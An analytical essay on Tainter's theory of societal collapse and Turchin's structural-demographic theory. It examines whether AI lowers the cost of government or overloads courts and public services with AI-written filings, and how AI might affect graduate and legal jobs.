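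Economists have found a similar pattern using more than patent data. *Big ideas are getting harder to find*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes work by Bloom and his team showing that the number of Americans in research and development has risen more than twentyfold since 1930, while the ideas produced per researcher have fallen sharply. The extra researchers have more than made up for the decline, and the economy has kept growing. This matches the left-hand side of the peak in the worked example, where returns fall but the surplus still grows.

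The cause of the decline is also debatable. Tainter assumes that researchers made the easy discoveries first. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* accepts that this may be correct, but calls it only one possible model and warns that its intuitive appeal may mislead people. If the cause is instead how people organise research, for instance, they could reverse the decline.

### Two formal models

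Bardi and colleagues tried to reproduce Tainter's curve with a simple model of an economy. It has four stocks: natural resources, productive capital, bureaucracy and pollution. Bureaucracy here includes the army, the court and the priesthood. Production, the flow from resources into capital, is

$$P = kRE(1+B)$$

where *R*, *E* and *B* are the sizes of the resources, the capital and the bureaucracy, and *k* is a constant. Bureaucracy therefore helps production, but it also draws wealth out of the productive economy. When the resources can't renew themselves, production at first grows along with the bureaucracy and later declines, usually faster than it grew. Cutting the bureaucracy afterwards doesn't restore the earlier prosperity.

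In the model by Bardi and colleagues, a graph of production against bureaucracy looks much like Tainter's curve. They take this as support for him, but it is weak support because the model society fails by running out of resources. A simpler version of the model with no separate bureaucracy gives a similar curve, as does their graph of American whaling between 1820 and 1880, which uses ship tonnage in place of bureaucracy. Whalers had trouble because they had killed too many whales, and running their ships differently would not have brought the whales back. Bardi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared Rome's income in coin with the size of its army, but that graph doesn't show whether the cause was costly government or exhausted mines.

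Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2021), in *A dynamic network model of societal complexity and resilience*, came closer to Tainter's own mechanism. They simulated 400 people linked at random, all of them labourers at the start. The energy produced at each step is

$$E = R\,(N_L + N_C^{\varphi})$$

where *N<sub>L</sub>* is the number of labourers working alone, *N<sub>C</sub>* is the number linked to an administrator, and φ, slightly above 1, is the gain from coordination. *R* is the state of the harvest, usually good and occasionally terrible. Whenever energy per person falls below a minimum, the society turns one more labourer into an administrator, who then produces nothing.

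The first administrators raise output by coordinating many labourers. Later ones have few labourers left to coordinate, and each appointment removes another worker, so output falls. The society responds to the shortage by appointing another administrator, and the cycle repeats until everyone is an administrator and production stops.

Schunck and colleagues found two ways the society can delay or avoid collapse. Administrators can delay it for a long time if they raise productivity by more. The society can also last if people switch roles at random, at a rate of at least one person per step. With frequent switching, just over half the people end up as administrators, and the society survives with energy at only about half the required minimum. Switching below the one-person threshold can make things worse by spreading administration faster.

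The simulation shows that Tainter's premises can produce a collapse even without exhausted mines. But, as Schunck and colleagues acknowledge, it builds in his first premise in an extreme form, because the society answers every shortage by adding an administrator and has no deliberate way to dismiss one. They also cite an earlier simulation, by Guzmán and colleagues, in which the ruling class could not outgrow the food supply and collapse faded away once societies became complex. The result of such a model thus depends on whether anything limits the growth in the number of officials, and historians would have to establish case by case whether such a limit existed.

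### Weak points and Tainter's replies

Complexity is difficult to measure. Bardi and colleagues use the size of the army for Rome, Schunck and colleagues count administrators, and Tainter refers at different points to occupations, officials and kinds of artefact. These measures don't necessarily rise and fall together. Benefits are even harder to measure, since there is no Roman record of what peace on the Rhine was worth to a farmer in Gaul. Tainter concedes that no ancient society kept the records needed for a quantitative test, so he asks only whether his theory makes sense of three cases: Rome, the Maya, and Chaco, a society in what is now New Mexico whose communities shared food across a dry basin.

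Modern records are better, but they don't always measure marginal returns, which are the subject of Tainter's theory. He reports that the productivity of American health care fell by nearly 60 percent between 1930 and 1982. He calculated this by dividing life expectancy by the share of national income spent on health, which gives an average return. That average would fall even if every extra dollar were well spent, because lifespans can't grow as fast as budgets.

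Tainter's first premise is the most doubtful. Complexity often does not solve any problem for the people whose labour and taxes support it. In his own Maya case, rival cities built more and more monuments while the health of ordinary people got worse. He suggests that the monuments helped to deter attacks, which may be true, but they also glorified kings. Kemp goes further and makes rulers' extraction of wealth central to his account of collapse.

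Tainter replies that it makes no difference why complexity arose. Even a purely exploitative ruler has to buy loyalty or pay for force, and both become more expensive. This answers the point about costs but leaves the benefits unclear, because a ruler and a peasant get different returns from the same army. A ruler might gain from expansion long after it had begun to harm everyone else. If the people who pay for expansion can't make the state stop, nothing keeps it from expanding past the point where the benefits to society peak. Popular control might therefore protect a society against this kind of collapse, although Tainter does not test that.

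Critics can also object that the theory can explain any failure after the fact. Tainter lists four ways in which returns can decline, which together cover every case in which benefits fall behind costs. He also reinterprets rival theories in his own terms. If a society runs out of resources, for example, he takes this to mean that the cost of finding more had become too high. He treats this breadth as a strength, but it also means that almost nothing could count against the theory, especially as he holds that Rome would have fallen later to the Arabs, Mongols or Turks if Germanic tribes had not toppled it.

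Tainter's best reply is that shocks alone don't explain why the same society survived earlier ones. Chaco survived three droughts in the tenth and eleventh centuries, then broke up during a fourth that began in 1134. But the fourth drought lasted almost fifty years, which makes the example less convincing.

Tainter adds that a state can collapse only in a power vacuum, because a strong neighbour would otherwise take over its territory and govern it. He thinks this is why Europe has seen no collapse since Rome. Its states were rivals, so peasants who let their own government fall would only have come under another one. He suggests, as an idea for further study, that they demanded a say in government instead. Few places today lie in a power vacuum, which limits how far the theory applies to the present. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (2025) also cautions that the societies Tainter studied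 were far smaller and less connected than today's global economy.

Fossil fuels are the largest exception to the expected decline. People in England turned to coal because they had cut down too much forest. Coal was dirtier than wood and cost more to obtain, and the mines flooded as they went deeper, so engineers developed steam engines to pump them out. Coal became the greatest energy subsidy in history. In the worked example, a fuel that doubled the benefit at every level, to 40√*C*, would move the peak from 100 to 400. A society spending 400, which previously had no surplus, would then have a surplus of 400 without dismissing any officials.

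Tainter accepts that subsidies work, but expects each one to bring diminishing returns. He reports that the energy gained from each inflation-adjusted dollar invested in American energy production fell by 18 percent between 1960 and 1976. The 1976 figure comes three years after the 1973 oil embargo, so it may reflect politics as much as geology. He also attributes Europe's escape partly to luck, since there happened to be new resources to find. In *Energy, complexity, and sustainability* (Tainter, 2011), he argues that people can't simply choose to use fewer resources, because new problems will keep forcing them to use more.

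Tainter may be right that the decline will return, but he doesn't say by when. Each new subsidy would postpone it again, and AI might be one if it makes government cheaper. Two centuries of growth on coal and oil therefore don't refute the theory, and another century of growth wouldn't refute it either.

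## Whether AI lowers or raises the costs of governing

Coal made energy cheap and so postponed the decline that Tainter expects. AI could postpone it again by making government cheaper to run, but people who write to governments, sue them or attack them can use AI too. A tax office that drafts replies in seconds gains nothing if letters arrive faster than its staff can check them.

### AI as a subsidy

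The argument that AI will make complexity affordable again runs as follows:

1. Most of the cost of running a court, a tax office or a benefits agency is the pay of people who read, draft, check and decide.
2. AI can do much of that work for less than they earn.
3. Officials may lawfully use it, and correcting its mistakes costs less than it saves.
4. Some offices and rules that used to cost more than they returned therefore become worth having.

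In the worked example from the discussion of Tainter's theory, a society got a benefit of 20√*C* tonnes of grain by spending *C* tonnes on complexity. Its surplus peaked at 100, when *C* was also 100. Let *C* now count units of complexity, each of which used to cost one tonne. If AI halves that cost, the surplus becomes

$$N = 20\sqrt{C} - \frac{C}{2}$$

One more unit now pays for itself if it returns just half a tonne, so the best level rises from 100 units to 400.

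| Units of complexity | Surplus without AI | Surplus with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 150 |
| 225 | 75 | 187.5 |
| 400 | 0 | 200 |

If a society expands to 400 units and then loses its AI, perhaps because a supplier fails or a court bans the system, its surplus drops from 200 to zero. The expansion also adds little surplus for that risk. At 100 units, AI raises the surplus from 100 to 150, and quadrupling the number of units adds only another 50. A society that stopped at 225 units would get most of that extra 50 and still have a surplus of 75 if the AI failed. Tainter's account gives little reason to expect such restraint, since every addition up to 400 increases the surplus while the AI lasts.

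The blog post *How AI Is A Sign Of Collapse* applies Tainter's theory in the opposite way, by treating AI as one more expensive layer of complexity. It quotes Jim Covello of Goldman Sachs, who expected the build-out of AI to cost over $1 trillion and asked what trillion-dollar problem it would solve. The post's low estimate of AI's abilities is out of date, but its point about costs is fair. Unlike coal, which supplied energy, AI consumes it. AI is a subsidy only if it saves more than its chips, data centres and electricity cost, so the halved price in the example has to include all of them.

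### AI as a source of load

The opposing argument is about the people on the other side of the counter:

1. Writing an appeal or a lawsuit used to take time and skill, and governments relied on this to limit how many they received.
2. AI removes most of the effort, and it does the same for people who write software, draft rules or plan attacks.
3. Someone still has to check what arrives, and checking gets cheaper more slowly than writing does.
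4. Offices that use AI to keep up can't manage without it afterwards.

There is good evidence that the effort of making requests and claims held demand down. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, note that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many eligible people have claimed in the past. Some governments keep their procedures burdensome on purpose. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33 percent. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, argues that people never pursue most of their legal claims because the barriers are too high. He expects AI to give more people access to justice, though the courts may deliver it less well.

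Much of the extra load is therefore legitimate. A disabled person who finally claims a benefit adds to the agency's work, but the agency exists to pay such people.

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) uses an example from outside government to support the claim that checking lags behind writing. In February 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received five times its usual number of submissions, many of them AI-written, and closed to new stories for a time. American federal courts can't close to new cases, and only Congress can give them more judges. *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the surge in requests to governments, mentions that poor AI-written reports of software flaws have also swamped software companies' inboxes.

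AI could cut the cost of governing while adding to the work, and the two effects could cancel out. Suppose each unit of complexity costs half as much, but the society needs twice as many units to get the same benefit because of extra filings and attacks. The best level is then 200 units, twice what it was before AI, but the surplus is still 100. If the government's own AI then fails while everyone else's keeps working, the surplus at 200 units falls to zero. Cutting back to 50 units, the new best level, restores a surplus of only 50.

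### Waiting times near full capacity

The grain example leaves out delay, which can grow very suddenly. Suppose that cases reach an office at random and that some take much longer than others. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from filing to decision, in years, is

$$T = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

where μ is the number of cases the office can close in a year and λ is the number that arrive. An office that can close 100 cases a year takes 0.1 years per case, or about five weeks, when 90 arrive. When 99 arrive, it takes a whole year. A 10 percent rise in cases has made the wait ten times as long.

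If AI raises the office's capacity to 120, the wait at 99 arrivals falls to about two and a half weeks. But if AI also raises arrivals to 119, the wait is again a year. Above 120 arrivals, the backlog keeps growing until arrivals fall or capacity rises.

Longer filings can increase waits as much as extra ones. If every case takes 10 percent more work, an office that could close 100 a year can close only about 91. If 90 cases arrive each year, the wait then rises from five weeks to more than a year. The effect of AI therefore depends on whether it speeds up the office's work more than it increases the number and length of filings.

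### Lawsuits without lawyers

The best data come from the American federal courts. Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For about two decades, people representing themselves made up a steady 11 percent of cases. By the 2025 fiscal year, their share had reached 16.8 percent. The number of such cases had risen from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while the number of cases with lawyers had hardly changed.

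Almost all of the growth came from plaintiffs rather than defendants. It was concentrated in cases where much depends on a clear written account, such as civil rights complaints, and was nearly absent from patent and securities cases. All but six states exceeded their previous record.

Shah and Levy also counted entries on the docket, the court's running list of filings, orders and hearings, during each case's first 180 days. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases had 158 percent more entries per court than before AI, because there were more of these cases and the average number of entries in each rose from 16.9 to 23.3. Entries per case also rose 23 percent in cases with lawyers.

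Yet the courts closed about the same share of self-represented cases within 180 days as they had before the pandemic. Judges dismissed a similar share of those cases, about 60 percent before AI and 63 percent after. The courts may have had spare capacity, since five cases in six still involve lawyers on both sides. Judges and clerks may also be giving each document less attention, a loss of capacity that wouldn't show up in case durations.

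To test whether AI was involved, Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark they cite for the detector did not include legal text and that such tools often flag human writing by mistake. However, the detector flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, which answers much of this objection. Few of the available documents came from people without lawyers, so the test provides less evidence about them.

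It is harder to show that AI caused the extra lawsuits. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts suggests that rising consumer debt could also have driven people to court without lawyers. He notes that self-represented filings rose by nearly 13 percent between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession. The recent rise is about six times as large, so debt probably doesn't explain all of it. It could explain some, because foreclosures and consumer credit disputes are among the types of cases that increased.

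*The New Pro Se* (2026), a University of Miami study of about 2.8 million filings, found a similar rise in filings but no improvement in win rates. Judges were more likely to dismiss complaints that showed signs of AI use, and those cases ended at earlier stages. The higher dismissal rate is compatible with the stable outcomes Shah and Levy found, because they compared all self-represented cases before and after AI, while the Miami study compared complaints with and without signs of AI. A plausible explanation is that AI helps people write something that looks like a lawsuit without giving them a better case.

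State courts hear nearly all American cases, and AI use there may be even more common. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* describes a Stanford study of civil suits filed in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties in 2026. Excluding debt collection, more than a third showed signs of AI-assisted writing. Many state courts were already close to their limit, which is where a small increase in work does the most harm in the queue example. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that panellists at a Stanford conference described judges with more than 100 cases on some mornings, and one panellist said that eight in ten hearings are delayed.

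### Requests, objections and appeals

Schmitz and colleagues looked for similar surges in other parts of government. They used AI models to search for evidence on 2,288 services in 12 countries, and a person reviewed the results. They kept a case only if there was a plausible way for AI to increase demand, signs that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source attributing the change to AI. This left 84 cases in 11 countries, including requests for government records, objections to British local plans, comments on German environmental assessments and disability claims in Brazil.

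In 87 percent of the cases, people used AI to write text and handled the rest of the process themselves. Hardly any cases involved AI agents that navigated government websites on their own, so the surges so far come from a fairly simple use of AI. Requests became longer or more complicated in 90 percent of the cases and more numerous in 60 percent.

Reported increases in information requests, appeals and complaints vary widely. Transport for London received a record 4,769 information requests in 2025–26, only 5 percent above its earlier peak, according to *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. British benefit appeals have risen by over 60 percent since 2022, according to a column in Computer Weekly. Some German social courts, which hear welfare disputes, had 55 percent more cases in 2025 than in 2024 and attribute the increase largely to AI. Complaints to Britain's housing ombudsman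 rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, and those to America's consumer finance regulator rose fivefold, Сизов reports.

A change in benefit rules or an increase in bad landlords could also produce numbers like these. Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. Only 25 of their 84 cases have figures over time, and because they searched only for surges, they can't say how many services have had no surge.

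Officials' accounts of longer letters are harder to explain without AI. British local government lawyers told *The Guardian* that most complaints had become ten times as long and that one ran to about 200 pages, 凤凰网 reports. Some complaints cite foreign court rulings that don't apply in Britain. Staff still have to read them because they may contain a genuine grievance. Thomas (2026) reports in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* that Newport City Council in Wales described a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints that was still growing.

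None of this amounts to a breakdown. In their paper, Schmitz and his co-authors call the effects so far moderate and consider an acute collapse of services unlikely, mainly because governments can make it harder to apply for them. The account in Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* is more alarming, with the researchers warning that authorities will soon run out of capacity.

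They consider services most exposed where a successful claim is worth money and difficult paperwork used to put people off. Courts and tax offices both fit this description. In the Netherlands, firms working for a share of the proceeds filed so many objections to the property valuations used to set local taxes that the government stopped the firms from collecting fees on some objections.

### Limits on who may apply

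Governments had responded in just over half of the 84 cases. In 14, they made applying harder, which is the quickest remedy. Australia considered bringing back fees for information requests. Japanese officials blocked some computers from commenting on the national energy plan and dismissed comments in batches.

Courts are setting limits too. In November 2026 a Florida appeals court prohibited a disbarred lawyer from filing documents on his own behalf in his case (Hill 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). A month earlier, a judge on British Columbia's highest court warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to AI filings (Mach 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*).

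Measures like these protect an institution's capacity but take away some popular control. Information requests, consultations and appeals are among the few ways people can find out what an office is doing and make it change course between elections. A fee high enough to deter nuisance requests also deters a poor person with a good case, while a company can afford to pay it. Overload might therefore leave institutions working well but less responsive to the public, which is closer to what writers on gradual disempowerment fear than to the kind of collapse Tainter describes.

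Doing nothing can also reduce popular control. Some of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected were organised campaigns, including mass challenges to American voters' registrations. If officials treat ten thousand machine-written comments as ten thousand opinions, whoever sent them drowns out people who wrote their own.

### Whether offices can catch up

Governments can instead use AI to handle the extra work. They did so in 21 of the 84 cases, for example to sort public comments or detect forged medical certificates. They usually used it for only one step of the process. Wiltshire Council in England is considering using AI to summarise long emails and draft first replies.

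The evidence that AI makes government offices more productive is much weaker than the evidence that it adds to their workload. Digital Watch's *UK urged to prepare for agentic AI in government* repeats figures from IBM, which sells such systems, that credit AI with saving 3,300 hours of personnel work at an English hospital trust and 800 hours a month at a New Jersey agency. Even if the figures are right, they don't show that either office handled more cases, since staff may spend the saved time checking the AI's work or on something else. Faster personnel work also doesn't speed up replies to patients' complaints.

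Courts have been slower to adopt AI than the people who use the courts. The newsletter *oyez oyez ai* cites a 2025 survey in which 17 percent of American state courts were using generative AI and another 17 percent planned to within a year. Some other countries have gone further. Morocco, for example, uses it to draft preliminary judgments in labour and traffic cases.

Courts have good reason to be cautious about adopting AI, since a wrong judgment does more harm than a badly written complaint. But people who file complaints can use each new model as soon as it appears, while a court may first need new rules or a change in the law. This delay alone could overload courts for years, even if AI eventually helps them as much as it helps filers.

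Adopting AI to keep up also creates the dependence described in the worked example. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulates institutions that hand over more decisions as their own staff lose the ability to make them. In the simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a right to contest decisions. These timescales come from assumed equations rather than records of real offices, so they are not reliable evidence about timing. A real office could also keep enough trained staff to handle its most urgent cases by hand.

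Nearly all the figures on overload come from years in which the public had taken up AI and most offices had not, so they can't show whether the overload will last once offices have the same tools. A useful test would introduce AI in some offices and not in similar ones facing the same rise in filings, then compare how long people waited. It would also have to count wrong decisions, because an office can clear a backlog by deciding carelessly.

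## Elite overproduction and AI's effect on graduate jobs

If offices use AI to clear their backlogs, they will need fewer lawyers, analysts and clerks. That is a saving in Tainter's theory, but it is also a danger in structural-demographic theory, because educated people who can't get the positions they trained for have often led revolts. According to this theory, political instability grows when living standards fall, too many people compete for elite positions, and the state runs short of money, all at about the same time.

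### From Goldstone to Turchin

The political scientist Jack Goldstone set out the theory in *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991), which covered England, France, the Ottoman Empire and China. He compared revolutions to earthquakes, in which pressure builds over decades until a small event releases it. Researchers can measure the pressure, but the event is nearly impossible to predict. Nobody could have foreseen, for example, that a Tunisian fruit seller would set himself on fire and so begin the Arab Spring.

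In seventeenth-century England, the pressure came from prolonged population growth. Workers outnumbered jobs, so wages fell. Cheap labour enriched employers and landowners, and the number of families expecting elite positions grew faster than the number of positions. The state's finances also weakened, and civil war followed.

Peter Turchin put the theory into equations. His *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability* (2013) divides the upper part of society into established elites, who inherited their position; new elites, who worked their way up; aspirants, who hope to join the elite or fear dropping out of it; and counter-elites, who turned against the established order because they failed. Counter-elites matter most for revolutions because poor people, though they may have stronger grievances, seldom have the contacts and organising skills to bring down a government on their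 own.

### The political stress index

Goldstone proposed combining the three pressures into one number, the political stress index. Turchin kept the idea and changed some of the formulas. His index is

$$\Psi = MMP \times EMP \times SFD$$

where *MMP* is mass mobilisation potential, *EMP* is elite mobilisation potential and *SFD* is state fiscal distress. Multiplying them means that each pressure makes the others more dangerous. If all three rise by half, the index more than triples.

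Mass mobilisation potential represents how ready ordinary people are to revolt:

$$MMP = \frac{1}{w} \times \frac{N_{urb}}{N} \times A_{20-29}$$

Here *w* is the relative wage, a worker's wage divided by GDP per person. *N<sub>urb</sub>*/*N* is the share of the population living in cities, where people can organise more easily. *A*<sub>20–29</sub> is the share in their twenties, the age group that radical movements recruit most easily.

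Elite mobilisation potential represents competition for money and for office:

$$EMP = \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \times \frac{E}{sN}$$

Average elite income divided by GDP per person is *ε*, and the number of elites is *E*. The number of government posts is *sN*, where *s* is the number of government employees per person and *N* is the population.

State fiscal distress combines debt with distrust:

$$SFD = \frac{Y}{G} \times D$$

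*Y* is the national debt, *G* is GDP, and *D* is the share of people who distrust the government.

Most of these figures come from official statistics and polls. But nobody keeps a count of elites, so Turchin calculates their number and income from wages. If *e* is the elite share of the population and *λ* is the share of people in work, then

$$\frac{de}{dt} = \mu_0\,\frac{w_0 - w}{w} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1-\lambda w}{e}$$

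where *w*<sub>0</sub> is the relative wage at which as many people leave the elite as join it, and *μ*<sub>0</sub> sets the speed of change. When wages lag behind economic growth, employers keep the difference, and more people become rich enough to join the elite. At first every member gains, because there is more to share. Later the newcomers dilute the shares.

Putting the second of these equations into the formula for *EMP* gives

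$$EMP = \frac{e^2}{s(1-\lambda w)}$$

so doubling the elite share of the population quadruples the pressure from elites. It also shows how much of the index depends on wages. For the United States since 1927, the curve for elite numbers is really a transformed curve of workers' pay.

Turchin therefore checks it against other evidence. Between 1983 and 2007, the share of American households worth more than $1 million in 1995 dollars rose from 2.9 to 6.3 percent. The number of candidates for the House of Representatives rose by 54 percent between 2000 and 2010. The candidate figures are more convincing, because economic growth alone can lift households over a fixed wealth threshold.

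He also applied the model to the northeastern United States before the Civil War. Relative wages started to fall in about 1820, elite numbers began to climb after 1840, and the index rose sharply in the 1850s, before war broke out in 1861.

### More aspirants or fewer positions

Suppose that 120 people compete for 100 elite positions, which leaves 20 disappointed. The table shows what happens when either number changes.

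| Aspirants | Positions | Disappointed |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 100 | 20 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 120 | 80 | 40 |
| 200 | 80 | 120 |

If 120 people aspire to 100 positions, 20 are disappointed. If the number of aspirants rises to 200, it less than doubles, but the number of disappointed people increases fivefold to 100. If there are still 120 aspirants but only 80 positions, the number of disappointed people doubles from 20 to 40.

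In most of the historical cases, the number of aspirants grew. AI would instead reduce the number of positions, and the effect would depend on how many aspirants there already were for each position. If there are 100 positions, losing 20 of them doubles the number of disappointed people when there are 120 aspirants, but raises it by only a fifth when there are 200. The shock would therefore be greatest in a society where nearly everyone who trains for a good job now gets one.

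### Examinations under the Qing

*Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China* (Orlandi, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) tests the theory on an empire that chose most of its senior officials by examination. China's population nearly quadrupled between 1700 and 1850, but the number of official posts hardly changed. The pass rate in the provincial examination in Beijing fell from 4.6 percent of 6,000 candidates in 1654 to 1.8 percent of 13,000 in 1874. The government also sold more than 315,000 degrees between 1820 and 1850 to raise money, which added to the surplus of people qualified for office.

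Hong Xiuquan failed the examinations four times before leading the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64, in which more than 20 million people died. His cousin Hong Rengan, another of its leaders, had failed five times.

What happened in the higher, metropolitan examination is closer to what AI might do to graduate jobs. About 6,000 people sat it in both 1742 and 1850, but the state cut the number of degrees from 310 to 209, so the pass rate fell by a third. The number who failed rose by only about 2 percent, from 5,683 to 5,791, because nearly everyone had always failed. The surge in disappointed candidates came from the lower examinations, where the number of candidates had multiplied.

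Orlandi and colleagues then built a stress index for each decade from 1640 to 1910. They measured popular hardship by farmland per person, elite competition by top degrees awarded per person, and fiscal distress by the government's deficit as a share of its revenue. The index explained about half of the variation in internal war, and its level in one decade helped predict internal war in the next. Droughts, famines and foreign wars had no significant effect once the index was included. The full index also did better than any of its parts.

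That is a respectable result, but it rests on 28 data points, some of which Orlandi and colleagues estimated by interpolation. Farmland barely changed and the number of top degrees changed much less than the population did, so the first two parts of the index largely track population growth. The study therefore can't separate the effect of frustrated scholars from that of hungry farmers. The third part reflects government deficits, which were partly a result of the wars that the index is supposed to predict. Defeating the Taiping cost the government more than 290 million taels of silver. Comparing one decade with the next reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the largest rebellions lasted longer than a decade. The index did peak in the 1840s, before the Taiping Rebellion began, which supports the theory.

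### The forecast for 2020

In February 2010 Turchin published a one-page letter in *Nature* forecasting that the next decade would probably bring "growing instability in the United States and western Europe". His forecast went against the trend, since political violence in these countries had been declining for 25 to 40 years.

Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, checked the forecast against database counts of anti-government demonstrations (peaceful gatherings of at least 100 people) and riots (violent clashes involving more than 100). By 2018, both were roughly ten times as frequent in the United States as before 2010. Britain followed the same pattern, and unrest also rose in France, Italy and Spain.

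Few theories of history have produced a dated forecast that came true. But Turchin and Korotayev were assessing their own work. They compared the database with an independent one and found similar trends, but that comparison stops in 2010, just before the rise that the forecast predicted.

A more serious problem is that the index and the unrest didn't move together before 2010. American riots peaked in the late 1960s, well before the index started to climb. The index then rose for thirty years while riots became rarer. Turchin and Korotayev attribute the 1960s peak to a separate cycle of about 50 years, which they leave out of the index. That cycle peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, and its next peak was due around 2020. The cycle and the index both predicted unrest in the same decade, so the successful forecast can't show that the index was responsible for its success.

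Independent tests of structural-demographic theory are scarce. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, reviewed 127 works in the mathematical study of history that Turchin founded. The theory was the main subject of 35 of them, but only two set out to test it. These were the 2020 retrospective and a work by Georgescu, which identified conditions that limit how well the theory applies to industrial societies. Sixteen more applied the theory to particular cases, and most of those reported a good fit without specifying what would have counted as a bad fit.

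An accurate forecast of unrest would not imply collapse in Tainter's sense. All five countries kept their courts, tax offices and parliaments throughout the 2010s, and past crises have had no typical outcome.

### An ageing population as the rival explanation

In *Using AI to model future societal instability* (2025), the Oxford researchers Zeng, Blank and Schroeder argue that trouble will instead come from welfare states struggling to pay for pensions and health care as the working-age share of the population shrinks. They expect that share to fall between 2010 and 2050 by about 15 percentage points in China, about four at most in the United States, and about two in Sweden and India. On this basis they predict a fiscal crisis in China and stability in Sweden, with the United States and India in between because both would have to find more money for the elderly.

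They leave education out of their model, arguing that groups with high status and low pay have long existed without destabilising politics. The failed scholars who led the Taiping Rebellion are a problem for this argument, although they had gained neither the status nor the pay.

Zeng and colleagues offer a competing forecast more than a test of Turchin's. They project each government's budget by extending the last three years in a straight line to 2050, and those lines show no crisis anywhere. Their forecast of a crisis in China comes from their reading of the population figures. They also gave their data to Claude, which predicted that both revenue and spending would fall in China as a share of GDP, but they could not see how it had reached that answer.

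The two explanations are compatible, since an ageing population would increase the state fiscal distress in Turchin's index. Both also apply to China, where the share of people with a university education is rising steeply. If AI did the work of the missing workers and the government could tax the proceeds, pensions would become easier to fund, but the same automation could leave more graduates without the careers they expected.

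### Who counts as elite

The fiercest criticism of Turchin is that he defines "elite" inconsistently. The political scientist Yascha Mounk complains in *There Is No Surplus Elite in America* that Turchin defines it by wealth for the nineteenth century and by positions such as elected office for the present. Francis Fukuyama made the same objection in his *New York Times* review of Turchin's book *End Times* (2023), noting that the elite is sometimes the top 1 percent of earners, sometimes the top 10 percent, and sometimes anyone with a degree.

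Mounk tests two versions of the idea against American evidence. If the elite means people with comfortable incomes, he sees no surplus. The median household income was $117,600 for people with a bachelor's degree and $80,610 overall. Only about 5 percent of recent graduates aged 22 to 27 were unemployed. Many took jobs that didn't require a degree, but the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that this was no more common than it had been three decades earlier.

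If "elite" means people in rare and prestigious positions, such as professors and famous novelists, there have always been too many applicants. Most of those who fail find decent work elsewhere, and they don't seem to have caused the largest recent change in American politics. Mounk points out that Donald Trump's allies, such as Steve Bannon, have little in common with historians who can't find a university post, and that most of Trump's new voters are working-class.

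Mounk also considers Turchin's outcome, instability, too vague to test. Turchin treats the whole period since the 1970s as unstable, and Mounk asks whether the 1980s were really more unstable than the 1960s. He notes that before the Civil War, riots in the northern states Turchin modelled peaked between about 1825 and 1835, two decades before the index rose sharply.

Turchin's published work answers some of these objections. The retrospective on the 2010 forecast named a decade and counted riots and demonstrations, so the forecast's outcome was reasonably clear. Working-class support for Trump also fits the theory, in which members of a breakaway elite lead and discontented workers follow. On graduates' comfortable incomes, Turchin replies that averages hide a widening gap between winners and losers, citing lawyers as an example. He has not changed his mind about the cause of the instability.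 His list of writings on *political instability* shows that in April 2026 he began a series of essays on *End Times* and reissued a 2013 post about the roots of the current crisis.

Turchin's answer on definitions is only half convincing. He and Korotayev argue that researchers have to adapt the model to each state because institutions differ. That justifies using different measures for a state that selects its elite by examination and one that selects it by election, but not changing the measure within one country and period. In the 2013 paper, the American elite is a small group whose size Turchin checks against the numbers of millionaires and candidates for Congress. When he writes about AI, he worries about graduates, and more than 100 million Americans have been to college.

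Mounk does accept that thwarted graduates have destabilised poorer countries, as Samuel Huntington argued in 1968. In South Korea in 1960, law schools produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could absorb. Mounk's best objection to Turchin is that American graduates, unlike Korean ones, mostly get the lives they expected. If AI changed that, the objection would no longer apply.

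### Lawyers, AI and civil war

Turchin expects AI to be more destabilising than earlier automation because it threatens people with advanced degrees. Earlier automation and other changes mostly harmed men without degrees, who lacked the organisation to fight back. He worries most about lawyers, because Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all trained in law, and in the United States a law degree is the surest route into politics for anyone who isn't very rich.

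Turchin argues that America already had a surplus of lawyers, with 4 for every 1,000 people by 2010, up from 1.5 in 1970. Starting salaries split into two groups during the 1990s. About a quarter of new law graduates now start on around $190,000 and about half on around $60,000, with hardly anyone in between. Many in the lower group owe $160,000 or more. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44 percent of legal work. He expects people to adapt eventually, but only after about a decade of upheaval.

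The number of American federal cases with lawyers hardly changed in Shah and Levy's data, so there is little evidence yet from the courts that clients are abandoning lawyers.

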